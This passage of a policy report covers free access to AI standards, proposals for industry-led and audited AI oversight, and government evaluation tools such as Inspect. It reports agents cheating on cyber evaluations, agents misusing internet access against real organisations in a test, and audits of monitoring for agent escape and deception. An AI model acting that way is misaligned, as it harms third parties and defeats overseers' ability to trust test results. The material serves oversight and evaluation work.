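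The second case, C-155/24, concerned an EU directive that limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking objected that the ISO method does not account for smokers covering part of the filter when they hold a cigarette. It argued that the standards could not bind it because the EU had never published them in the Official Journal. A court in Rotterdam agreed, and the Dutch food safety authority and several tobacco companies appealed.

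On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the foundation on that point. The foundation had been able to read the official standards, so it could not demand a different method merely because the EU had not published them. But the Court also held, according to its *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), that access to such standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". It added that the EU must bear the cost of free access where EU legislation imposes duties by referring to international standards and aims to protect interests such as health, particularly if the standards are subject to intellectual property rights.

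CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and pointed out that the Court had again not ruled on whether copyright exists. The passage on costs fits their view better than Soroiu's because it allows for protected standards. They went further by describing the judgment as confirming their current approach to access, but in the official statement of its decision, *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union set four conditions for access and approved no particular system.

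Neither judgment requires free access to ISO/IEC 42001, because following it does not give a firm a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The reasoning of the 2024 judgment should apply to JTC 21's standards once the Commission cites them, but some European standards reproduce ISO and IEC texts in whole or in part. According to Kommerskollegium's *Uncertainty in Standardisation*, the Commission read the 2024 judgment as requiring free access to all harmonised standards, including those taken from international ones, without compensation. ISO and IEC challenged this in court. The 2026 ruling on costs helps their argument for payment, but it concerned standards that a directive made compulsory, whereas harmonised standards under the AI Act are voluntary, at least formally.

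### How read-only access works

After the 2024 judgment, national standards bodies set up platforms where people can read harmonised standards for free. Visitors to the German platform can read the text on screen, but still need a paid licence from DIN to download or print it. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, published by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, reports that in early 2026 CEN and CENELEC were responsible for 24,982 European standards, 3,614 of them harmonised, and that DIN offered 446 of the harmonised standards for free, or about one in eight.

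Reading on screen is enough for someone who wants to know what a standard requires, but it is much less useful to an engineer who has to mark up clauses, share them with colleagues and compare them with test records over several months. Standards bodies intend this difference because it gives businesses a reason to keep buying.

Access is patchier in the Netherlands. ILP Lab's *Report on opening technical standards and copyright* describes a test in which researchers requested harmonised standards under the Dutch freedom of information law. Officials systematically refused, saying that the standards were already publicly accessible. But NEN's free portal covered only some of them. Most of the rest were behind a paywall, or available only to people who visited in person and accepted conditions that prevented effective use. The researchers found similar problems in France. Such access probably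 does not meet the Court's later requirement that access be both "general" and "effective". The German platform might meet it for the standards it carries, but it also omits most harmonised standards.

CEN and CENELEC disagree. According to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*, they think document requests and national versions of international standards already provide enough access, and that the EU institutions have no immediate duty to publish the standards at issue in the cigarette case or organise access to them.

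### The American cases

Public.Resource.Org had been involved in a similar dispute in the United States for longer, and had acted more directly by buying standards that federal or state law refers to, scanning them and posting them online. ASTM International, which writes standards for materials and products, sued it in 2013 along with two other bodies that write fire safety and building standards.

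The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in September 2023 that posting standards for free, on a non-profit basis, was fair use, an exception to copyright, where the law had incorporated those standards. Public.Resource.Org was informing people about the law, and it had to reproduce the standards in full because the law had adopted them in full. The court found the evidence on lost sales inconclusive. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about fifteen years, but the plaintiffs produced no economic analysis showing that this had hurt their market, and ASTM's sales had grown. Like the court in Luxembourg, the appeals court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

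In April 2026, an appeals court in Philadelphia sided with UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online and had also reproduced ASTM standards. KAN reports that the court found that standards largely lose their copyright once they become part of legislation, and that fair use takes precedence over the right to exploit them commercially. These are separate grounds, because copying something that has no copyright doesn't require a fair use defence. On either ground, the decision appears to extend legal protection for such copying beyond nonprofits.

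In Europe, readers can get the text from the Commission or through a national platform, but the right to republish it remains in dispute. American law protects people who republish the text, though readers depend on someone having done so. A start-up that wanted to build a compliance tool around the text of a standard would therefore have a much better legal argument in Philadelphia than in Berlin.

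AI standards may often fall outside the American rulings too. A firm in Texas, for example, might rely on ISO/IEC 42001 as a recognised framework under the state's safe harbour. That would give the standard some legal effect, but the state has not written the standard's text into law, and a court could reasonably find this connection too loose to justify free copying.

### Who else could pay

Standards bodies reply that somebody has to pay for the work. *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the 2024 judgment, explains that they hold the copyright in harmonised standards and rely on sales to finance their activities. The money pays for the staff who run committees, edit drafts, organise votes and maintain the catalogue. It generally doesn't pay the experts, whose employers cover their time. Another advantage of sales income is that it comes from thousands of buyers, none of whom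 can threaten to withdraw it over a clause they dislike.

It is uncertain how much of this income is at risk. Harmonised standards make up about 14% of the CEN and CENELEC total, and a body that gave them all away could still sell the rest. But they may bring in much more than 14% of the revenue, because manufacturers who need a presumption of conformity can hardly do without them. DIN's publishing arm told KAN that it had seen no financial damage so far, partly because the standards bodies interpret the judgment narrowly. This is reassuring about read-only access, but it does not show that the bodies could survive free downloads.

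Public funding would make free downloads possible. Slovenia's economy ministry now uses tax revenue to help fund the national standards institute, which makes harmonised standards available for free. As with Inspect, the argument for public funding is that extra copies cost almost nothing. But a standards body that depends on a ministry's grant is easier for the ministry to influence, and independence from government was one of the main reasons for preferring standards bodies. Paying a fixed amount for each standard the EU cites would reduce this danger because officials could not adjust the payment to reward a particular text, though they would still decide which standards to cite.

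Membership fees have supported free standards on a large scale. ETSI, the third European standards organisation, works mainly on telecommunications, gives its standards away and gets most of its income from members. In its 2025 report to the Commission, ETSI says its business model differs from that of CEN and CENELEC. Large telecoms companies have good reason to pay, because their equipment has to work with everyone else's. A hospital or a ten-person company gets less from membership. If fees rose to replace sales, the members best able to pay would be those that already have the most experts taking part. ISO would also have to charge national bodies in poorer countries, including Kenya's, more, or charge the richer ones enough to make up the difference.

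The British, French and Spanish standards bodies earn most of their money from services such as certification and training, and little from selling documents. This model could suit ISO/IEC 42001 well, because the text could be free and companies would pay for the audit. The audit costs more than the text, and companies that only want the advice can decline it. But a body that sells audits gains from standards that require more auditing. DIN stays out of certification to protect its position as a neutral moderator. It is instead trying sponsorship, in which a ministry or industry association pays for everyone's access to a particular standard. It is also developing an AI assistant that answers questions about standards and cites the relevant clauses.

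Public payment is the most convincing of these options for standards with legal effect, because the EU chooses to rely on them, the public benefits, and the Court already put the cost on the EU in the cigarette case. The argument for charging for access is stronger when a standard has no legal role and companies buy it to win customers, as with ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe today.

### The proposed EU regulation

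Regulation 1025/2012 governs the European standards system. The Commission announced a revision in January 2025 and proposed a replacement regulation on 6 October 2026. The proposal would guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law through dedicated repositories, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Access would no longer depend on how generously each national body interpreted the Court's ruling.

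The proposal would also reduce CEN and CENELEC's control over the work. The Commission could turn to other standards organisations for urgent or highly specialised tasks, and it would have clearer rules for using common specifications as a fallback. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the plan on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software and expects open source groups to benefit. The Greek open technologies organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ is more wary in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026). It supports the wider choice of standards organisations but wants common specifications to remain a last resort, and it notes that another pending EU proposal sets a different procedure for them.

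Free repositories would help small companies most, but would not give them a say in writing standards. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (3 December 2026), three European small-business organisations welcomed the proposal's aims and called for stronger representation. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. Until a new regulation takes effect, the 2012 rules apply, and a company that wants to read a harmonised standard for free has to use its national body's platform or ask the Commission for a copy.

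## The case for industry-led standards and private evaluators

Companies already do much of the work in standards bodies, because they employ many of the experts who write the drafts. Supporters of industry-led standards want to skip the national votes and let the firms that build and test AI models set the rules more directly, usually under some government supervision. They first argue that a developer can run a serious test more easily than a government institute can. To find out whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's network, a tester needs the model, ideally before release and in a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The tester also needs people who know how to attack networks and enough computing power to let the model try many times. The developer has most of this on the day it finishes training, whereas a government institute has to negotiate for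 the model, compete for the people and buy the computing time.

### What private firms can offer

Private evaluators' clearest advantage is pay. A testing body funded by industry can pay engineers close to what AI companies pay, while government agencies usually have to follow public pay scales. Even people who distrust industry control accept that pay matters. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect people who can test the most advanced models in a scientifically valid way to be the scarcest resource after access to the models, and observe that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

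The free-rider problem used to justify public provision is also milder among the few leading developers, because each can see who is not contributing and a shared test costs little compared with training a model.

Competition between evaluators is useful while nobody knows which methods work, because conflicting results can expose a mistake that a single shared scorer would hide. However, it again makes it hard for the hospital in the earlier example to compare its two bids. That drawback would outweigh the benefit for an established product, but it may not for frontier models (the most capable at any time), since Nguyen and colleagues find no settled science of how to assess them.

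All this shows that companies have to take part in testing, but not that they should decide what counts as safe. A bank needs an outside auditor even though its own accountants know its books better than anyone. The designs below differ mostly in how they are meant to draw on the companies' knowledge without giving them the final decision.

### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body for the United States, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules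 and hears appeals against its penalties. An industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision is called a self-regulatory organisation.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new body first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer released the weights. Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, keep their computer systems secure, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

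A lab would then share each new frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. Working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, the body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also test agents for deception and attempts to bypass their safety restrictions. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market.

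Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The labs would help write the early tests, which the body might update every quarter. Later the body would write its own tests and keep the questions secret from the labs, so that they couldn't train models to pass.

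FINRA has power over brokers because they cannot do business without it. Hassabis's body would lack that power during its voluntary phase, when a lab that disliked a result could stop sending models. Hassabis thinks labs will want the prestige of frontier status, and they may while the scheme is voluntary. But once testing becomes compulsory, frontier status would bring a possible 30-day delay and the risk of failing. A developer just below the threshold would then have a reason to stay there, or at least to keep its scores on the qualifying benchmarks below the threshold.

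Review before release may also come too late. Several of this year's break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, before or apart from any release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks that now emerge earlier, during development. Hassabis's body could respond by coordinating a slowdown among the labs, which most regulators cannot do. Rival companies that agreed to slow down on their own would risk breaking antitrust law, which is a practical reason for federal supervision.

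Two of Hassabis's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, praised the proposal, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major labs agreed at a high level, and that the body could ideally start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

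They agree less about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Microsoft has since moved in a similar direction. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside tests by developers and qualified third parties. The company wants governments to build on the standards already emerging in industry but keep authority over the requirements.

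### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen something looser than any of these proposals. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

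- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
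- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies control their financial reporting in much the same way, and boards know how to run such a system. The weak point is the standard the auditor applies. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's own controls, and the six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The companies therefore set the standard, at first separately and later perhaps together. Suppose one company's monitoring software reads every record of what its agents do, and another's reads one record in a hundred. If both programs run as designed, an auditor could report that both companies' controls work. An auditor with high standards might object to the second program, but the company chooses the auditor.

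The accord also carries no penalty for companies that ignore it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding." A company that breaks a public promise can still face a claim for deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission handles under federal law. But Duball notes that Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

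Supporters see the accord as a first stage. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions open. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that the text allows only vaguely for later laws or regulations. The accord could matter before any such laws are passed if a court used it. A claimant suing one of the six companies for negligence could argue that the company had itself agreed that a careful developer uses outside auditors.

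Plans for an American self-regulatory organisation are less advanced than the accord. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from 17 July that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump was planning a ten-person board to oversee AI safety at the time of the accord. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its members.

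The Force would be a natural place to develop a FINRA-style plan, given Bessent's part in the July proposal and Clayton's past as chair of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. But the Force is made up of officials, while the self-regulatory organisation, which is still a proposal, would need member firms, rules that bind them and a source of fees.

### Auditors and the four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much outside auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their networks. Brundage and colleagues also argue that with private auditors, the public would not have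 to rely entirely on governments having enough expertise, capacity and agility. Some of the paper's many authors work for evaluators or insurers, such as Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably gain from more demand for audits.

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and so can be more confident in the conclusion. For example, an auditor at a higher level would rely less on a developer's word that its monitoring catches any agent that tries to leave a test environment.

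AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. For example, the auditor might run its own escape attempts on the version the company offers and read the logs the company selects. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the baseline for frontier AI in general.

At **AAL-2**, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. The auditor might interview the engineers who respond to alarms and find out whether the monitoring also covers models that only employees use. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

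At **AAL-3**, the auditor assumes still less and examines the full range of relevant systems and procedures. In the example, it would need its own evidence that the logs are complete.

At AAL-4, an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, such as a hidden set of agents that the monitoring never covers.

Brundage and colleagues consider audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and call for research and trial audits to change that. Until then, an honest audit report must include a warning that a determined company could have misled the auditor. The accord's requirements for outside assessment are broad, and a company could apparently satisfy them with an AAL-1 audit.

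The paper covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would compare a company's practices with its own safety policies, regulations and industry best practice, and they could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. This is more demanding than checking whether existing controls run. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when they stopped being true. A finding about a model might last only days if the developer changed the model that week, while one about how the board handles safety reports could last much longer.

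A company that pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would limit this with standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also say the field urgently needs to explore other ways of paying auditors. They would put the auditors under a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit America's listed companies. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but the government would have final approval of its standards, so private auditing would ultimately depend on a public authority, much as FINRA depends on the SEC.

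### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They would let competing private organisations write the detailed rules as well as check compliance. The government would decide what result it wants and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every AI company in the field would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one, and switch. The government would audit the regulators and revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the result.

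For example, the government might decide that assistants for clinics may give dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 10,000. One regulator might require long tests before release, while another might allow an early launch but have nurses review conversations every day. The ten-person company would pick whichever was cheaper for its product. If the nurses caught more errors at a lower price, that regulator would win customers and others would copy it. FINRA and ISO don't allow this kind of experiment because each gives a whole industry one set of rules.

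Companies will also be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. The government can deter leniency by threatening to revoke a regulator's licence, but only if it can measure the result. That is hard even in the simple case. If an assistant fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations on average, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when n is about 30,000. To be reasonably sure that one assistant met the target, the government would need about 30,000 conversations without a single dangerous answer, and someone with medical knowledge would have to judge them all.

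A government cannot license a private regulator on the basis of how many biological attacks its customers' models assisted. For the worst risks, it would have to use a substitute, such as performance on a set of tests, which someone would have to write. Regulatory markets look better suited to ordinary products with frequent, visible errors, like the clinic assistant, than to the frontier risks that Hassabis has in mind. In either case, the government needs the measurement skills that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

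### Shared benchmarks and separate money

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, shows that industry can build shared tests without a regulator. It became known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Chip makers compete hard on these benchmarks, which let them compare results on the same terms. In 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety benchmark. It tests a model with thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to self-harm, and other AI models help judge the replies. MLCommons publishes some prompts for practice and holds back others for the official grade.

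Most of the grades compare a model's unsafe replies with those of a reference system. A buyer can therefore see which of two models does better, but a "good" grade means roughly that the model is as safe as others already in use. A hospital would have to decide separately whether that is safe enough. It could use the grade to screen the underlying model, but would still have to test the assistant on its own patients' questions.

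Nguyen and colleagues build on this kind of cooperation in their reply to Hassabis. They think a body modelled on FINRA is a reasonable idea but object to giving every job to one industry-funded institution. They see the closest parallel in the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA deals with this danger by having more public than industry governors on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt this is enough, because the public members' own interests can shift over time.

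They would split the work into three functions with separate finances. The first is writing specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without influence from AI companies' money. The second is infrastructure, the shared testing equipment that every evaluator can use, which the developers would pay for, perhaps through MLCommons. The third is the evaluations themselves, which would go to institutions with a record of serving the public. For example, RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified defence work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which defends civil rights, would together coordinate existing evaluators in governments, universities and non-profits.

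The split limits the harm industry's money can do, because a company that pays for a server has less influence over the result than one that pays for writing the pass criteria. But equipment also affects what people test. If the shared software handles short conversations well but cannot run an agent for a week, evaluators will tend to test short conversations, regardless of what the specification requires. The people who write the specifications would need some control over the infrastructure budget, or at least a way to demand missing features.

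Neutral funding is harder to find. Governments are the obvious source, but their money would bring back the political pressure that the industry model was meant to avoid. Charitable foundations could help if their wealth does not depend on shares in AI companies. Writing specifications costs little compared with large-scale testing because it needs far less computing power, so a public grant too small to fund all of Hassabis's proposed body might cover this part. The specification writers would still need advice from people who have built frontier models, most of whom work for the developers.

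Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring, since a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for work on issues such as privacy. Otherwise, foreign governments will be reluctant to accept an American industry body's verdicts, and the public may distrust tests that cover only what companies and security agencies fear.

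Developers now decide, release by release, what an outside evaluator may see, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Nguyen and colleagues' most practical suggestion is that developers commit money and model access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. The six signatories of the White House Accord could write such terms into their contracts with auditors now, without waiting for Congress or a new organisation.

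## Whether government evaluation software works and is used

Two well-known private evaluators use a government's software and still reach their own conclusions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, each wrote an evaluation framework and later moved to AISI's Inspect. Both already had software that worked, so their decisions to switch are better evidence of Inspect's quality than AISI's descriptions of it.

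### One test from start to finish

An Inspect evaluation has three parts, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*. A dataset holds the test questions, usually with the right answer or grading guidance for each. A solver gets the model's answer, either by prompting the model or by running it as an agent that can use tools and take many steps. A scorer grades the answer. Inspect also logs the whole run.

Suppose the ten-person company with the clinic assistant has written 200 messages of the kind patients send. In one of them, a patient whose chest has felt tight since the morning asks for an appointment next week. The company's note beside it says that the assistant should send the patient to emergency care. Apart from the lines that load Inspect and the text of the company's instructions, the test is this short:

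```python
@task
def clinic_messages():
    return Task(
        dataset=csv_dataset("patient_messages.csv"),
        solver=[system_message(CLINIC_RULES), generate()],
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

An engineer starts the test with a one-line command that names the model. Inspect reads the patient's message from the file, adds the company's instructions (`CLINIC_RULES`) and sends both to the model. Perhaps the model offers an appointment on Tuesday. Inspect then gives that reply and the company's note to a grading model, which should mark the reply wrong. After all 200 messages, Inspect reports the share the assistant got right.

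UK AISI's *Tutorial* explains that the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader. This default could spoil the test, because a model that wrongly offered Tuesday may also mark that answer correct. Naming a different model takes only a few more words in the command, but a company without a testing department would have to know to do it.

The log lets someone else catch such a mistake. The engineer can open it in a web browser, find the Tuesday reply and see how the grader marked it. The company can also send the log to the hospital, whose doctors may disagree with the grader.

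To test whether the assistant can book appointments as well as talk about them, the company would use a different solver. Inspect's built-in agent lets the model reason, call a tool, read the result and repeat until it submits an answer. The company could give it a copy of the booking system inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment where mistakes do no damage. The scorer would then check whether the right appointment had moved to the right day. The company can cap messages, time, cost or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) so that an agent that gets stuck does not keep running.

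### What AISI has added

Writing the test code for a published benchmark takes longer than the clinic example suggests. UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, a shared library of ready-made tests, in November 2024 because organisations were struggling with this work and had no shared standards of measurement. The library had more than 70 evaluations after eight months and more than 200 by June 2026.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the repository's maintainers check new entries. Groups of five to ten volunteer engineers spend five weeks turning published benchmarks into Inspect code. They run a leading model on the new version and compare its score with the published one. If the scores differ by more than 5%, someone has to find out why. Differences this large are fairly common, because benchmark authors don't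 report settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are.

The check is useful but rough, because volunteers often save money by running only 10–20% of the questions or stopping after spending $100. If the tolerance means five percentage points and the model scores 50% on the full benchmark, a flawless copy tested on 100 random questions would still fail about a quarter of the time.

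Another gap was that a score does not show why an agent failed. An agent may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, refuses, or has a broken tool. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests found both refusals and faulty tool use. Successes can also be misleading, because an agent may have cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

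Many of these transcripts run to dozens of pages, so AISI and Meridian Labs, whose founder J.J. Allaire created Inspect, built Inspect Scout to search them. The user writes a "scanner", which typically has a model answer one question about every transcript, such as whether the assistant refused to help. In the clinic test, this might find replies that decline to discuss anything medical. A grader could pass those replies as safe even though they wouldn't help a patient with chest pain. Scanners also make mistakes, so UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* has people check a sample of the results. NIST contributed to the paper behind this method and worked with Scout's developers on its features.

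In June 2026 UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook, which covers the infrastructure that supports the tests. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides this infrastructure into five layers. "Evaluate" is mostly Inspect. "Isolate" contains the agents, with stronger barriers for riskier tests. "Connect" manages and records researchers' calls to model providers and controls their cost. "Run" covers the researcher's machine, data and computing power, and "Scale" covers running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. Most teams had been building all this from scratch without documenting it.

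Good evaluation software does not make a test safe if people make bad decisions about how to use it. In August, two months after the Playbook came out, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has, and in a few runs they misused it, without needing to break out of a sandbox. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it restricted internet access, began monitoring runs live and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of them around the start of October. A ten-person company that downloads the same software will not have a team to make and monitor such changes.

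Transect, the newest addition, is for single runs that are too long for anyone to read. The evaluator first writes a reusable description of a type of test, including the kinds of activity to look for. Transect then places everything the agent did on one timeline, in order of its outputs. Some scanners copy facts from the record, such as how many tokens each step used, while others use language models to label what the agent was doing. The resulting report links each label to the passage it came from, so a reviewer can check it.

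Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tried Transect on an agent that had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper. The run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from helper agents, of which the main agent launched 79. Transect's timeline showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses, which a reader of the finished paper could easily have missed.

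Pilditch and colleagues set out Transect's limits. It labels helper agents by what the main agent told them to do, which may differ from what they did. Running the labelling models again can produce different labels. Several models may also agree on a wrong label, so someone still has to compare the labels with an expert's judgement. A demonstration on one run cannot show whether Transect helps reviewers reach better conclusions.

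### AI Verify, Project Moonshot and Dioptra

Singapore designed its tools more for businesses that want something to show a customer or a board. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released AI Verify in 2022. In 2023 it published the code and set up the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. AI Verify's technical tests were made for conventional machine-learning models that sort or score things, such as one that predicts which patients will miss an appointment.

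A company runs AI Verify on its own computers, so it doesn't have to hand over patient data. The technical tests check fairness by comparing error rates between groups, which would show whether the model wrongly flags older patients more often. They check robustness by altering the inputs slightly and measuring how much accuracy drops, and explainability by estimating which inputs influence the predictions most. The company also answers a long series of questions about how it manages the system, under principles such as accountability, data governance and human oversight, and points to documents that support its answers.

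AI Verify combines the test results and the answers in one report. Like NIST's risk framework, it sets no pass mark, and IMDA does not promise that a system that has been through the process is free of risk or bias. The answers depend on the company's honesty unless an outsider checks the documents.

Project Moonshot, which followed in May 2024, does a similar job for applications that use language models. Its basic unit is a "recipe", which combines a dataset with a way of scoring the answers. A "cookbook" is a set of recipes for one purpose. The user connects a model, picks a cookbook and gets a report, which can show scores as grades from A to E. Moonshot also has a red-teaming mode, in which people or automated attack programs try to provoke harmful replies, and the user can send the same attack to several models at once. Someone who doesn't program can do much of this through a web page,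 which is easier than writing even the short Inspect script above. A hospital manager would also find a grade easier to read than a log, but a grade gives less detail.

Google, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines and Standard Chartered were among the organisations that tried the early version of AI Verify. In a 2025 pilot, IMDA and the foundation paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants found that the risks worth testing depended heavily on each application's purpose, and that they seldom had suitable test data at the start. Checking only the final output was often not enough, so testers also had to examine the steps inside the application. Participants found language models useful as graders, but only with careful design and human checks.

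These lessons are about testing in general, since the specialists could use their own methods. They suggest software like Moonshot handles the easier part of testing. The clinic company could run a cookbook in an afternoon, but it would still need the 200 patient messages and someone who knows what a good reply looks like.

NIST's Dioptra is a narrower tool, a free test platform for measuring how attacks affect a machine-learning model. A typical experiment makes hardly noticeable changes to images and measures how far the model's accuracy falls, then repeats the attack with a defence in place. Dioptra records each experiment's settings so that others can repeat it. The platform is useful to a laboratory studying image recognition but of little help to a company checking whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

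### Who uses the software

The most informative account of a switch to Inspect is Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* (November 2024), which describes a three-month trial where staff built evaluations with Inspect and ran them at scale. Apollo's own framework fit its needs more closely, and staff expected to lose some control over design and wait longer for new features. Moving the existing tests could take weeks. But they expected Inspect to provide features, such as secure sandboxes, that would have taken them months to build, and they had found it painful to convert tests for partners who used other software.

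The team behind Inspect also mattered. It often gave Apollo good answers to complicated questions within minutes or hours, and it delivered several features the morning after Apollo asked for them. This is evidence that free government software can have fast, responsive support, though it concerns one capable team that shared many of Apollo's needs.

On the page for its old framework, *Vivaria*, METR recommends Inspect for new projects. It has also written *Hawk*, an open-source platform that runs Inspect tests on cloud computers, and its engineers contribute code to Inspect.

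There is less evidence about other users. AISI says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect, but does not name them in its announcement of the Playbook. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Playbook was one of several tools shown to the international network of government AI institutes at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, which does not establish that members use it. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) describes Inspect and its companions as the world's most widely used government-backed evaluation tools. Beaumont directs AISI, so this is not an independent assessment, and the comparison excludes most competing tools because they are not government-backed.

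More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code by June 2026. This is better evidence of use than a download count, because people who fix a program have usually run it. Automated systems may download the same package every time they test a piece of software, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. A low count can also mislead. METR describes Inspect as central to its evaluations, yet OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, lists no use cases, evidently because users don't submit them.

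For Singapore's tools, the easiest figure to find is the membership of the AI Verify Foundation, which is well over a hundred organisations. Membership does not show that a company has run AI Verify or Moonshot on a product, because it may have joined to support the foundation's aims, influence its work or sell testing services.

### From test results to release decisions

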